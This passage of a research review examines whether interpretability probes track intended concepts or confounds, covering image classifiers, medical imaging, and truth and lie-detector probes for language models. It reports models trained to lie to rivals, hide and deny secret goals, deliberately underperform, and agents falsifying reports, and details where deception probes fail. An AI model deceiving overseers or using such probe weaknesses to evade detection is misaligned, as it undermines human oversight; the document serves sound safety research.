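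| Probe | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Positive contributions inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Average of the two | 83.1% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary, with pooling | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines, with pooling | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of the two, with pooling | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

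Without pooling, training on outlines raised accuracy on random backgrounds by about four percentage points but lowered it on ordinary pictures by almost twenty. We should expect some of that loss when a probe stops using a helpful confound. But the trade-off is avoidable, since averaging the two directions and pooling them gave most of the improvement without any loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

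Even the best result on random backgrounds, 60.7%, is not far above guessing. The probes may be only part of the reason. Replacing a background produces an unnatural picture, and ResNet50 itself may rely on backgrounds, in which case its activations would carry less information about the object.

Training on outlines also can't exclude a confound within the object. Car probes trained this way tended to respond to shiny metal, while ordinary car probes responded more to wheels and roads. A cow probe trained on outlines could still learn to respond to a black-and-white hide.

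More training pictures helped the ordinary probes and those trained on outlines, presumably because a larger sample contains more exceptions. The extra pictures didn't help directions calculated as the difference between two averages. If 99 of 100 pictures of cows show grass, the one without grass hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to classify that picture correctly.

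### Plasters, rulers and pacemakers

In medicine, confounds often come from the equipment and habits of a clinic. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) examines networks trained on skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. In the skin photographs, colourful plasters tend to appear near benign lesions and rulers beside malignant ones. Pacemakers appear more often in chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts than in X-rays of healthy patients. A network that treats a plaster as a sign of a benign lesion could miss a cancer with a plaster beside it.

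To look for such reliance, Pahde and colleagues traced each answer back through the network to estimate how much each neuron had contributed. They then grouped pictures with similar patterns of contributions. One group that stood out among the pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, consisted of photographs with rulers. They also grouped the neurons themselves and found that the same ruler neurons contributed to both the answer "melanoma" and the answer "benign keratosis". Knowing that these neurons respond to rulers is therefore not enough to determine which diagnosis the network uses a ruler as evidence for.

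The search for unusual groups can miss a spurious source if the network relies on it often. When Pahde and colleagues inserted static noise into half of the electrocardiograms of one class, reliance on the noise became so common that it no longer looked unusual. Someone with medical knowledge also has to inspect each group, because an unusual pattern may be a valid sign of a rare condition.

Researchers can measure the harm a confound does by inserting it deliberately. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to endoscopy images showing disease, and microscope-like black circles to photographs of melanoma. They then tested the networks on images from all classes with the same additions, so that the additions no longer predicted the answer. The networks did much worse on these images than on clean ones.

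The researchers also tried to correct the networks. One method finds a direction for the artefact and removes the activation along it, but only in images that seem to contain the artefact. After this correction, a ResNet50 classified 97% of clean endoscopy images correctly and 92% of those with timestamps. For skin photographs, the figures were 87% without the circle and 60% with it, so the circle still reduced accuracy substantially.

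A direction for an artefact can also have a spurious source. Since pacemakers often accompany enlarged hearts, a "pacemaker" direction may partly respond to the enlarged heart, and removing it could remove medically useful information. Pahde and colleagues call such side effects collateral damage. In an experiment with artificially brightened chest X-rays, removing the "brightness" direction from one network's representation of every X-ray sharply reduced its accuracy on unaltered ones.

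### Neurons labelled "fishing"

An earlier experiment shows that a neuron's label may tell us little about its role in a network. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) developed an automatic way to label neurons. An image-captioning model describes the pictures that activate a neuron most, and a language model summarises the captions into several candidate labels. An image generator then makes new pictures for each candidate, and the method favours labels whose pictures activate the neuron strongly. The new pictures help to expose labels that fit only because of a correlation in the original pictures.

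Bai and colleagues applied this method to a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite photographs into ten kinds of land cover, such as forest, pasture and river. In one layer, 41.65% of the neurons received labels related to fishing. Removing all of these neurons changed neither the average accuracy, which was 95.26%, nor the accuracy for any of the ten classes.

The labels could still be correct. The pictures used for labelling included both ordinary and satellite photographs, so the neurons might respond to fishing scenes but stay inactive on nearly all satellite photographs. That would explain the result more simply than redundancy among the neurons. Either way, "fishing" describes what activates these neurons in a broad collection of pictures, and it doesn't describe anything the network needs to recognise land cover.

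Another 29.74% of the layer's neurons had labels related to pink or purple. Removing them reduced average accuracy to 24.33%, and accuracy fell to zero for six of the ten classes. Bai and colleagues conclude that these colours, which seem unrelated to the task, are spuriously correlated with those classes. The experiment shows that the network depends on these neurons, but removing nearly a third of a layer could disrupt the network whatever the neurons respond to. Removing an equal number of other active neurons would help test this. A colour may also be a dependable sign of some kinds of land cover. Testing whether it is spurious would require varying the colour while keeping the land cover the same.

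### Predictive features that humans don't recognise

A feature can look irrelevant to people and still be a good guide to the concept. Boge (2024) develops this point for networks used in science in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by using features that don't generalise beyond the training and test data. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" would instead be a network that succeeds by using features that do generalise but for which humans have no concept.

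Dretske's account allows for this possibility, since an activation could depend lawfully on a property that nobody has named. Boge also cites work by Ilyas and colleagues on changes to images that people barely notice but that make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this weakness to the classifier's sensitivity to features that are fragile but generalise well across the data. If they are right, a pixel pattern that means nothing to a person may still help classify new pictures.

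Boge's most detailed examples come from physics. In one, Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical particle. To test whether the network used the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from more basic measurements, they weighted the collisions so that all values of the mass were equally common. This removed the information the mass had provided. In one version of the simulation, that alone reduced the network to guessing. In another, they also had to remove information about the difference between the angles at which two particles scattered. Weighting the collisions is much like testing a suspected grass detector on the third dataset, where grass no longer predicts the animal.

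Another network, SciNet, learned to predict a pendulum's motion using a narrow layer of three units. One unit tracked the damping constant, another the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers could recognise this only because they already knew which quantities to compare the units with.

These examples show that networks can find useful quantities without receiving them as inputs, but physicists already had concepts for all of those quantities. So the examples don't establish that a network has found a dependable feature for which humans have no concept. Boge presents the problem as likely to develop, but not certain to. His argument shows that unfamiliarity is poor evidence that a feature is spurious.

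Chang and colleagues could equalise the mass because they knew it was the property to equalise, but researchers cannot do this for a property they have not identified. Physicists often train networks on simulated collisions, and Boge notes that these simulations can contain artefacts. Within the simulated data, a network that relies on an artefact could perform as well as one that has found an unknown physical regularity. A researcher might be able to distinguish them only by testing both on collisions recorded by a real detector.

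## Do probes for truth and deception in language models track truth?

Truth is harder to separate from its confounds than cows are from grass in images. A language model learns to predict the next word, and its developers then train it further to give helpful and honest answers. A true answer is therefore usually also the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, the one it has been instructed to give, and the one most people would accept. A probe that separates true statements from false ones could be responding to any of these properties.

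Researchers can separate some of these sources from truth by writing unusual prompts, but they can label a statement "true" only if somebody has found out that it is. A dataset can include popular misconceptions but not truths that no expert accepts, so the labels for "true" and "accepted by experts" will nearly always agree. The training text contains another possible source. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, cite an argument by Ravfogel and colleagues that a direction for truth can emerge simply because true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

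Most studies of these probes report AUROC, which for a truth probe is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false answer above every true one has 0.

### Early truth directions and their critics

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups reported that language models' activations separate true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues found a separating direction without using labels, and Marks and Tegmark found similar linear structure in several datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) lists further studies in which such directions worked on new topics, and others in which they failed.

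Levinstein and Herrmann, among the early sceptics, warned in 2023 that existing lie detectors might not generalise. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) recounts a confound that Bürger and colleagues identified in 2024, in which a direction learned only from affirmative sentences mixes truth with something that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Adding negated sentences to the training data separated the two.

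Confounds can also be much cruder. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies and honest answers about history, and it also perfectly separated lies from honest answers about geography and science. But every lie followed a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

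### A stress test of lie detectors

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions, on models that were role-playing. They wrote 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation. Each persona had about 100 yes-or-no questions that it should answer incorrectly. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered each question twice, once as the default assistant and once as the persona. Only the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, differed. After an automated judge and a human reviewer removed unclear cases, 8,916 answers remained.

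The study defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie, so a flat-earther persona's sincere claim that the Earth is flat counts as a lie. This definition suits a researcher who wants to protect users from falsehoods, but a probe that follows the persona's beliefs is not obviously defective. The study also excludes questions that the assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the true answer is always the assistant's default answer, so the study can't show that a probe tracks truth rather than what the assistant usually says.

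In the on-policy condition, each answer follows the system prompt that produced it. Six of the nine probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama, but a probe that detected only the prompt would have an AUROC of 1, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt.

To remove this confound, von Klinski and colleagues inserted both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, as if the model had just written them. A probe that responds only to the prompt would score 0.5. After this prompt, the true answer is out of character and less likely than the false one. As a control, they inserted both answers after the assistant prompt.

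Three smaller datasets each set one property against truth:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a game that awards points for false answers. After 16 rounds, it gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one in every pair.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
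- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands a number in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the model gives either the right answer in round brackets or a wrong answer, 11, in square ones.

The table gives the AUROC for each condition on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | On-policy | Both after assistant prompt | Both after persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
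| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.766 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.976 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.893 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
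| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.986 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.881 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.090 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The study's own training data | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

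The published probes did worst on compliance. Eight of the nine usually ranked a false answer in the requested brackets above a true answer in other brackets. The ninth scored 0.956, but it gets the order wrong in most other conditions, so that score is hardly a success. Likelihood can't explain all of these failures, because two of the probes that failed scored 1.000 when the false answer was the likelier one. The failures were less uniform on the Gemma models, each of which had at least one published probe that scored above 0.95 for compliance.

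The "Did you lie?" probe's score depended heavily on the prompt before the answers. It was 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt and 0.328 when they followed the persona prompt. In both conditions, the model would not have written at least one of the answers after that prompt, so inserting such answers can't by itself explain the drop.

### Training on answers that break the rules

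Von Klinski and colleagues built their own probe from the true and false statements in chat format, plus questions with an instruction that forces a wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. They inserted both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labelled each reply by whether it was correct.

These forced questions make up a third of the training data. In the other two thirds, the user asks for a fact, so the true statement is also the compliant one. A probe that relied on compliance alone would get about a third of its training examples wrong. The second dataset of cows and camels has similar exceptions, but in only 5% of the pictures.

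Adding the forced questions raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000, and the score with both answers after the persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.976. An earlier change had a larger effect on the persona score. Reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last word of a statement, raised it from 0.607 to 0.898 with the same training statements.

Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the perfect scores on the confound tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to separate these confounds from truth. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contained no personas. Under the persona prompt, the probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. On Gemma 3, however, it scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, and one of the published probes scored higher overall, at 0.934.

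A result on Gemma 4 suggests that other confounds remain. The "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests for that model, but only 0.171 with both answers after the persona prompt. Something other than the three tested properties must have caused the low score, and the new probe might fail in the same way on a test that nobody has devised yet.

### What a score below 0.5 means

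A probe that scores far below 0.5 ranks the answers consistently rather than at random, but by some property that correlates negatively with truth in the test. Jayabahu studied this in a game where the model's instructions state a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. The true bit and the answer that the game prescribes always match with allies, like "cow" and "grass" on the first dataset, and always differ with rivals.

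Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival on every trial tested. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low truth score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. Similarly, a truth score of 0.105 on the compliance test is a compliance score of 0.895.

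This doesn't always identify the other property. The model made almost no mistakes in the game, so the prescribed answer was nearly always the answer it gave, and the probe could have tracked either.

A low score also doesn't mean that the probe ignores truth. Suppose that t is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, that c is 1 for a compliant answer and −1 for one that breaks the rules, and that the probe's reading is

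r = αt + βc,

where α and β are positive. In ordinary data, c = t, so r = (α + β)t and the probe is perfect whatever the two weights are. In a test where c = −t, we get r = (α − β)t. The AUROC is then 1 if α is larger, 0 if β is larger, and 0.5 if they are equal. A probe that scores 0 may thus respond to truth almost as strongly as to compliance. A perfect score means only that truth outweighs compliance, and compliance may still shift the reading enough to put some answers on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

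To find out whether the activations still held the secret bit, Jayabahu fitted another probe on conversations with both allies and rivals. It scored 1.000 on the same rival trials, so a linear probe could still recover the bit. But this probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. Since the instructions state the bit, the probe might just have read a copy of it, but there is some evidence against this. In a version where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a similar probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4.

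### Choosing which directions a probe may use

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also found that a probe can fail even when usable information is present. They trained a deception probe on 231 role-play replies from Llama-3.1-8B and tested it in three other situations. In two of them, the model plays a trader who has used inside information. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 when the model reported on the trade and 0.874 when it answered a direct question about it. In the third, the model deliberately performs badly on some tasks, and the AUROC was 0.606.

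They then represented the activations using the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. Probes that used only these components and were trained on examples from each new situation scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the components contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies.

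Next, they looked for a small set of components that would let a probe trained only on role-play transfer to a new situation. At each step, they added the component that most improved performance on labelled examples from that situation. About 8 to 15 components were enough. On held-out examples, using these components improved the AUROC by 0.22 for the trader's report and by 0.23 for deliberate underperformance. But the method needs labels from the new situation, so it shows that a suitable set exists, not how to find one beforehand.

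Yoo and Skapars tried to do without those labels by asking a language model to describe each component and judge whether it would be useful elsewhere. Using the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for the trader's report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for underperformance.

The descriptions suggest that some of the components that transfer are also confounds, but broader ones. The judge described one as a contrast between denying something and giving details, and another as hedging in the style of a press office. Liars often talk this way, but as the judge noted, so do honest people who want privacy. A probe can therefore generalise to new kinds of lies by detecting evasive language and still miss a lie told plainly. The study covers one model and one source of training data, and it didn't test whether the components affect the model's behaviour.

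### Do sparse probes find the same neurons each time?

Some researchers look for a few neurons instead of a direction. They often train a probe with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss and so pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with non-zero weights are the candidates.

Our two units show why this is risky when activations are correlated. On the first dataset, only the sum of their weights a and b affects the predictions. If the sum is 6, the L1 penalty |a| + |b| is 6 whether one unit has all the weight or both have half. The penalty therefore doesn't favor either unit, and with real data, random variation in the sample can determine which of two similar units is chosen. An L2 penalty, a² + b², is 36 if one unit has all the weight and 18 if they share it equally, so it spreads the weight over both.

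Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested whether this happens with neurons that earlier work had associated with hallucination, or confidently giving false answers. They used an L1 probe on the 348,160 neurons in the feedforward layers of Gemma 3 4B, with three sets of questions. The overlap between two sets of neurons, or Jaccard similarity, is the number in both sets divided by the number in either.

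| Question set | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average overlap between resampled training sets | Share also among the top neurons under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedicine | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web questions | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The probe therefore doesn't reliably select the same neurons. For two sets of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means they share six or seven. No neuron appeared in the selections for all three question sets. Yet a probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedicine, which suggests the information is spread over many correlated neurons, any few of which can serve as a detector.

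Switching off nine selected neurons lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and switching off random neurons in the same layers didn't have this effect. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons detect hallucinations and have some influence on them, but that nobody has shown that the model represents hallucination in these particular neurons.

The labels also allow a confound. The researchers had the model answer each question ten times and kept only those it always got right or always got wrong. No question appears with both labels, so a neuron that responds to obscure subjects could be mistaken for one that responds to false answers.

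### Other results outside the training data

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which Llama 3.3 70B abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. The model's training as an assistant may have contributed to this low score. Probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before that training and 0.62 after it.

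The same probes also did badly when the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies in this setting because the user expects false ones. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, which they take as evidence for a general truth direction. But to do well when the model is asked to be dishonest, the probe has to rate true statements as lies, so it can't be following the truth of the sentence alone. It may be closer to a detector of violated expectations.

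Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and balanced them so that neither conversation length nor the number of messages predicted the label. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the reply to this question can each be honest or deceptive, and the dataset includes all four combinations, so a probe can't succeed by judging the first answer alone.

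The researchers then tested probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They trained one themselves and took the other seven from earlier work. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. It couldn't have relied on the text, which was identical, but it might have detected other differences that training left in the models. Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, and on five of the eight models the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. In these comparisons, however, the lie was always about a goal that had appeared in the model's training, so the probe might have detected the model's familiarity with the goal.

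One of the eight models makes familiarity a less likely explanation. It promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, only to business customers. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the honest ones. When a user of the free version asked, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, even though the goal was equally familiar in both cases.

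The model's own answers contain similar information. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to admitting and denying a lie when asked. Across the eight models, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss much of the deception when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

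### Three explanations for a failure

When a probe fails a test that separates truth from another property, the model may have no representation of truth, the probe may have missed one that exists, or the context may have changed what the model represents as true.

To test the first explanation, a researcher can fit a new probe on examples where truth and the confound disagree, then try it on new topics. If it succeeds, the activations contain linearly readable information about truth, and the old probe missed it. This happened in most of the cases above, including Jayabahu's game and the persona tests.

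A model may not use the information that a probe reads from it when it answers. When Jayabahu pushed the lying Gemma model's activations along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Ying and colleagues found that moving activations along their general truth direction made correct answers slightly less likely relative to incorrect ones, whereas directions specific to one kind of truth had the intended effect. So perhaps these models have no general truth feature in the sense of Level 3, which requires that the system use the information.

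The best evidence for a change in the representation itself comes from Lampinen and colleagues. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers, then told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, the false answers scored higher along this direction. The direction might have tracked the answer that the context called for, so they fitted a new one that separated factual from non-factual answers on opposite day too. They then replayed conversations in which the model discusses its own consciousness or describes itself as a god. The scores along the new direction also reversed for questions on these subjects, but stayed roughly the same for questions on basic science.

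The science questions stayed stable, so the probe hadn't simply broken down in a long conversation. But the direction could still reflect a confound that opposite day didn't remove, such as what the character would say about this subject. In the persona tests, a probe trained on forced answers still had an AUROC of 0.900 on the same model, though those conversations were only one turn long. Fitting a probe on disputed and ordinary facts from several long role-plays, then testing it on other role-plays, could separate the two explanations. If the new probe worked, the earlier direction had failed to track truth. If well-trained probes failed on the disputed facts but succeeded on the ordinary ones, it would be more plausible that the role had changed what the model represents.

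In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) caution that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They also found that a direction separating claims people of a past era believed from claims those people rejected was almost at right angles to the truth direction. A model can apparently represent what a character would accept separately from what is true, so one may change without the other.

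Researchers looking for such changes should use the same probe throughout. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe for each. With one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe fitted under a different instruction scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes scored perfectly on conversations with allies. Most of the difference came from the probe, but someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the instruction had reversed the model's representation of truth.

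Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the Bird Labs model, when it talks to users of the free version, plays a persona that "believes" it has no hidden goal. This may be right, but if researchers could explain every missed lie this way, no result would count against the probe, so they need evidence about the persona that doesn't come from the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for such evidence in another of the eight models, which secretly underperforms in mathematics. The probe's AUROC on this model's denials was only 0.63, and a separate method for interpreting activations suggested that the model might not represent itself as having the goal. When the conversation included an example of the model's underperformance, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

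## Can data alone single out a feature free of confounds?

Von Klinski and colleagues could train a probe that tracks truth instead of compliance because they wrote prompts on which the two differ. If the training data contain no such cases, no method that relies on the data alone can be trusted to find the right feature.

### Two concepts with the same labels

Suppose that a concept c and a confound b have the same value on every training example x₁, …, xₙ but differ on some other input x*. Like the two researchers who wanted a cow detector and a grass detector, one person labels the examples by c and another labels them by b, and both use the same learning procedure.

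1. Since c(xᵢ) = b(xᵢ) for every i, both researchers end up with the same list of inputs and labels.
2. A procedure that depends only on this list returns the same feature f to both.
3. On x*, f can match c or b but not both, so at least one researcher gets the wrong feature.

Choosing f at random doesn't help. If f has probability p of matching c on x*, its probability of matching b is at most 1 − p, so at least one researcher has no better than an even chance of success. The argument doesn't depend on how the procedure works, so it applies to linear probes, gradient descent and methods not yet invented.

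| Way out | Assumption it drops | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Add examples on which c and b differ | The properties coincide on every training example | Somebody has to find or make such examples |
| Add other information, such as where each picture comes from | The procedure depends only on inputs and labels | The information has to bear differently on c and b |
| Build in a preference, for example for shape over texture | The procedure has to work for both researchers | The preference has to suit the property the researcher wants |
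| Use the feature only where the coincidence continues | The feature has to be right on inputs such as x* | The coincidence has to be stable enough to count as a channel condition |

Every learning procedure is biased toward some features, but a classifier that reliably picks out language rather than computer code is useless to someone who wants a code detector.

### Exceptions when the labels contain errors

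On the second dataset, 50 exceptions are enough to tell the two units apart, because the cow-shape unit matches all 1,000 labels and the grass unit matches only 950. This works because the labels are correct. If some are wrong, neither unit matches every label, and the grass unit may even match more of them than the cow-shape unit does.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, construct such a case with coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape and its colour each match a binary label most of the time. The data come from two equally large sources and could have arisen in two ways. Either the label depends on the shape and the colour merely tends to accompany the label, or the roles are reversed.

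| | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Label depends on shape, source 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Label depends on shape, source 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Label depends on colour, source 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Label depends on colour, source 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either account, sources combined | 75% | 85% |

Under either account, both properties match the label in 63.75% of the combined data, and every other combination also has the same frequency under both accounts. More data of this kind therefore can't show which account is true. Knowing the source of each example can, because the property the label depends on has the same match rate in both sources. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture of sources, another process could have produced the same inputs and labels with different stable properties.

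They also trained networks on both versions and tested them on data where the unstable property matched the label only 10% of the time. The table shows the test accuracy.

| Method | Uses the source of each example | Label depends on shape | Label depends on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Inferring groups from the data | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
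| Ordinary training on the right property alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

The method that infers groups comes from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020). It assumes that an ordinary trained model relies on the spurious feature, and uses that model to divide the examples so that the feature's link with the label varies as much as possible between groups. Ordinary training favours colour in both versions, so the assumption is correct when the label depends on shape and wrong when it depends on colour. Accuracy drops from 67.2% in the first case to 17.8% in the second. The paper acknowledges that the method needs either advance knowledge of the spurious feature or a model that extracts it.

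Lin and colleagues propose forming the groups from information that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of each recording. This can help only if the spurious feature's link with the label varies with that information. If farmers everywhere and at all times kept their cows on grass, grouping the data by time or place would not separate cows from grass.

### Independent properties without labels

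A representation is disentangled if each property that varies in the data has its own entry. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning such a representation without labels is impossible unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data. The theorem applies even when the properties are statistically independent, so correlation between them is not the cause of the problem.

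Suppose a program draws pictures from two independent random numbers, z₁ for the size of the animal and z₂ for the brightness of the background. Each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If we plot many pairs (z₁, z₂) as points, they form a round cloud. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Rotating a round cloud doesn't change its shape, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normally distributed, but each depends on both size and brightness. A second program could start from u₁ and u₂, rotate them back to get size and brightness, and draw the picture. The two programs produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, so the pictures don't show which program drew them. If a method recovers the numbers used by one program, it has mixed up those used by the other.

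For properties with other distributions, one can convert each value to its percentile, then to the value at that percentile of the bell curve, and reverse these conversions after the rotation. Locatello and colleagues use this construction to show that, for any two or more independent properties with a continuous distribution, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new property depend on every old one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinitely many pictures would not be enough to tell the original properties from the new ones.

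Size and brightness are probably more natural properties than their sum and difference, but a method designed to favor them for that reason relies on the kind of assumption the theorem requires. Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of disentanglement, since real data may have structure that a method with suitable assumptions can exploit. Their proof covers only independent properties, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

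Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Their later paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion with over 14,000 models.

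### Pairs, environments and interventions

A little extra information can exclude the rotated numbers. If two pictures have the same background but animals of different sizes, z₁ differs between them and z₂ stays the same, whereas u₁ and u₂ both differ. Someone who knows that only one property differs can therefore reject the rotated description. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves that the separate properties can be recovered from pairs of related observations under weak additional assumptions. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) works out what can be guaranteed from labels for only some properties, from pairs that match in a property, and from pairs ranked by a property.

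Causal representation learning also allows the hidden properties to influence one another, and tries to recover both the properties and these influences. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) write in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that there is "no hope" of this with a single dataset of independent samples. They use several datasets, or environments. The hidden variables V₁, …, Vₙ produce the observation in the same way across environments, x = f(V), but an intervention has changed how one of the variables arises.

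An intervention on a variable is perfect if it removes every influence on the variable from its causes. Suppose farmers put cows on grass and camels on sand, so that the animal affects the background. A photographer who chooses each background by tossing a coin intervenes perfectly on the background, and the result is like our third dataset, where each animal stands equally often on grass and sand. If the photographer only waters the grass and leaves the cows on it, the intervention is imperfect because the animal still affects the background. Imperfect interventions are generally not enough to single out a feature free of confounds.

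Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover two hidden variables, unless the distributions happen to match in a special way. For any number of variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough. The researcher doesn't need to know which variable an intervention changed. But the method recovers the variables only up to their order and scale, so the researcher still has to work out which one is the animal.

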